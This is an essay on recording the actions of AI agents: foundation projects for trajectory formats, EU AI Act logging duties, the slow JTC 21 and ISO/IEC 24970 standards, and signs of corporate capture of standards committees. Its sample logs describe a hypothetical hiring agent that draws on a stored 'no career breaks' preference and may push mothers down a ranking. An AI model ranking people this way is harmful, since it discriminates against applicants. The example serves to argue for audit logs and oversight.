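The Agentic AI Foundation has published a guide to tracing goose sessions with OpenTelemetry. Another post, on reproducing an agent's run, lists what a record should capture, including the model's responses, tool results, state, permissions and human decisions. OpenTelemetry's default traces leave out much of that. A third post describes a protocol for recording when people approve or override an agent's actions. None of these articles commits any member to emitting the data.

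The maintainers of an existing trajectory format could also submit it to the Agentic AI Foundation, which lists observability among the areas where it wants projects (*How to Submit your Project to the AAIF*). Until this year, the foundation accepted only projects that were widely used in production. *Catch Them Early* (Surtani, 2026) explains a new entry level, the Sandbox, for projects with working software, an active maintainer, and either some outside interest or a convincing reason to exist.

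A Sandbox project gets a neutral home but no funding. It has 12 months to apply for the next level, which requires production use by two unconnected organisations, code from at least two organisations over six months, and a growth plan. Harbor's trajectory format, ATIF, already has outside users and could probably enter the Sandbox. The signed-record proposal would first need software that people can run.

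Surtani, the foundation's chief technology officer, argues that neutral governance is much easier to set up early than to add later. He cites the merger of OpenTracing and OpenCensus, which he considers a governance problem rather than a technical one. The history only partly supports him, because OpenTracing's neutral governance didn't prevent the split, and much of the merger's delay came from technical work. Neutral governance can make a merger easier to negotiate, but the projects still have to do the technical work.

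### EU logging duties without a list of fields

No law requires agents to use MCP, but the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep logs, whether or not their makers see any benefit. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, assess people for loans or serve as safety parts in certain products.

Article 12 requires automatic logs that help people spot when the system may present a risk, monitor it after sale and oversee its operation. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep them for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period.

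Lawmakers specified fields for only one group of systems, those that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. These systems must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result. For other high-risk systems, Article 12 leaves the choice of events open, which is why fields for tool calls, memory and delegation are missing.

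Suppose an employer uses an agent to rank 120 job applicants, and one provider's product produces this log:

```
09:00:00  run started
09:00:41  ranking saved, 120 applicants
```

Another provider's product records the same run in more detail:

```
09:00:00  run started
09:00:06  memory read: "manager prefers people without career breaks"
09:00:11  tool call: search_applications
09:00:19  task delegated to scoring agent
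09:00:41  ranking saved, 120 applicants
```

If the ranking put many mothers near the bottom, an investigator could find a likely cause in the second log. The first log doesn't show that the system had a memory. A regulator could argue that the first log fails Article 12 because it doesn't help anyone spot the risk, but the provider could reply that the Act never mentions memory.

The duty also covers only the logs each company controls. The employer may hold the agent's instructions, the software provider its tool calls, and the model's developer its reasoning text. Unless all three use a common identifier and keep their clocks consistent, an investigator may have trouble putting the events in order. Pustozerova and colleagues list inconsistent clocks as a technical difficulty in reporting agent incidents.

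### JTC 21 and the logging standard

The EU usually leaves such details to standards bodies. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) divides governance into laws, standards, procedures for assessing compliance, assessment tools, and certification. For logs, Article 12 is the law. A standard would list the events to record, and an assessment procedure might run a known task and check whether each event appears in the log.

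In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards for the AI Act, including one on logging. Experts on their joint AI committee, JTC 21, draft the text, and the national standards bodies of the member countries vote on it. If the Commission accepts a standard and cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the matching legal requirement (a "presumption of conformity").

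Because of this presumption, the exact wording of the standard matters. If the logging standard left out memory, the provider of the two-line log could cite both the standard and the Act in its defense. Companies could use a weak logging standard to protect themselves from a regulator, whereas a weak version of MCP would mainly disappoint its users. Violating these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

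For logging, JTC 21 is relying on an international project, ISO/IEC 24970, which aims to set common requirements and an information model for recording events in AI systems. The joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, two global standards organisations, leads the project. Working internationally saves companies from having to follow two standards, but it also gives countries outside the EU a vote on text that may later support EU law. By late 2025 the project had a Draft International Standard, a complete text that national standards bodies can vote and comment on.

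JTC 21 missed the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025 for the European standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish the main standards by the last quarter of 2026. The two bodies let a draft skip its final vote if it had already passed a public consultation and ballot, and they gave the most delayed texts to a small drafting group. These measures leave fewer chances to delay a standard or object to it, and a small group is easier to influence than a large committee.

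The Commission cited the late standards when it proposed to postpone the high-risk requirements. Lawmakers agreed. They gave systems such as the job-ranking agent 16 more months, until December 2027, and gave AI in products that already have their own safety laws 12 more months. If a provider in the first group would spend €300,000 a year on logging and the other requirements, the delay saves it €400,000. Companies that had prepared early gain less, and they still don't know which fields a regulator will expect.

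W3C's Agentic Integrity Verification Specification Community Group has started developing records of agents' sessions that anyone can verify, and cites the lack of a prescribed format as a reason. Publishing a specification through a community group doesn't make it a W3C standard or give it any status under the AI Act.

### Company experts and slow committees

Companies that save money from a delay have a motive to slow the work down, and many company employees sit on JTC 21. For *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, identified 143 members of the committee and classed 55% of them as representatives of companies or consultancies.

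That share is better evidence of who drafts the standards than of who approves them. Experts shape a text long before anyone votes on it, but national bodies cast the formal votes. Companies can still influence those bodies through the national committees that set each country's position.

It also treats companies as one group, though they often want different things. A bank that buys an agent may want detailed logs to blame the supplier for failures, while the supplier may prefer short ones. A small firm that sells auditing software would gain from strict requirements. All three would count toward the corporate share.

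Company employees also have knowledge that the committee needs. An expert's employer is a reason to check their arguments, but the side they will take can't be predicted from it. For example, David Filip, a contributor to the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues, lists both the ISO/IEC AI committee and Huawei as his affiliations, and the paper calls for more detailed records of agents than the law requires.

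The best-known statistical evidence on delays in standard-setting comes from the IETF, the internet standards body, where anyone can take part and working groups decide by rough consensus. In *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), Timothy Simcoe investigated why its standards took longer to produce between 1993 and 2003, as the internet became commercial. In his model, members who have more to gain from a particular design hold out longer before accepting a compromise.

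Simcoe used the share of working-group emails from company addresses as a measure of commercial interest. Busy groups might be slow for reasons unrelated to commercial interest, so he compared proposals for formal standards with other IETF documents, such as informational ones. Both kinds need writing and review, but companies have less reason to fight over a document that nobody has to follow. Commercial participation was associated with longer delays for formal standards in particular, and Simcoe linked these delays to conflicts over who would gain.

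The comparison rules out some simple explanations, such as a general shortage of reviewers, but not all of them. For example, companies may send more people to groups whose standards are technically difficult. JTC 21 also differs from the IETF because its standards support a law and cover subjects, such as fundamental rights, that few engineers have had to standardise. Some of its delay would probably have occurred even without commercial conflict.

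Simcoe's result also shows why delay is poor evidence that a company has captured a standards committee. A committee can be slow because several companies want different outcomes and none of them controls it. If a single company did control it, the committee might quickly finish a standard that suited that company.

### Signs that would point to capture

Objections to specific proposals are better evidence of members' motives than a membership list. Suppose an expert proposes that the logging standard require a record of every memory read, and a vendor's employee objects that memories contain personal data. The committee could offer to record only the time of the read and a code that identifies the stored text. If the vendor accepts, its objection was probably about privacy. If it rejects every version and offers no alternative, self-interest is a better explanation, especially if other companies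 already log memory reads without trouble.

Changes between drafts can also show who gained. In ISO standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. If one draft stated that a log "shall" include tool calls and a later draft changed the word to "should", a company could follow the standard without recording any. The change would be easy to defend if tests had shown that recording tool calls was impractical on small devices, but it would look more like capture if only companies that wanted to avoid the requirement had supported it.

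The public record of Do Not Track's working group documents this kind of pressure, because it includes the advertising industry's proposal and the chairs' reasons for rejecting it. Corporate Europe Observatory's count doesn't provide similar evidence for JTC 21, and the fact that Anthropic's employees hold vetoes doesn't show that they have used them against a rival. A researcher could test this by checking whether MCP's maintainers have rejected proposals from competing companies more often than others of similar quality.

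Such a study would be possible because the MCP project requires its maintainers to make their decisions and supporting discussions available. The foundation's Technical Committee also records its meetings and lets anyone watch. JTC 21's working drafts and discussions are mostly open only to participants. In 2024 the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in free access to standards that support EU law. However, the case concerned finished standards, and a researcher looking for capture needs the drafts.

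Outsiders can join JTC 21 through their national standards body, and European organisations that represent consumers, workers and small businesses can take part without a vote. The main obstacle is time. If following the logging standard, one of many, took one day a week for two years, a campaign group would need to pay for roughly 90 working days, or €36,000 at €400 a day. A large vendor can spend that much to protect a single product.

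This imbalance in funding could produce a weak standard even if nobody blocked a proposal or acted in bad faith, because the people who would ask for more detailed logs would be absent. Public money for independent experts would help, but it would do little for the Agentic AI Foundation's Associates, who can already attend for free and have no vote on which projects the foundation accepts.
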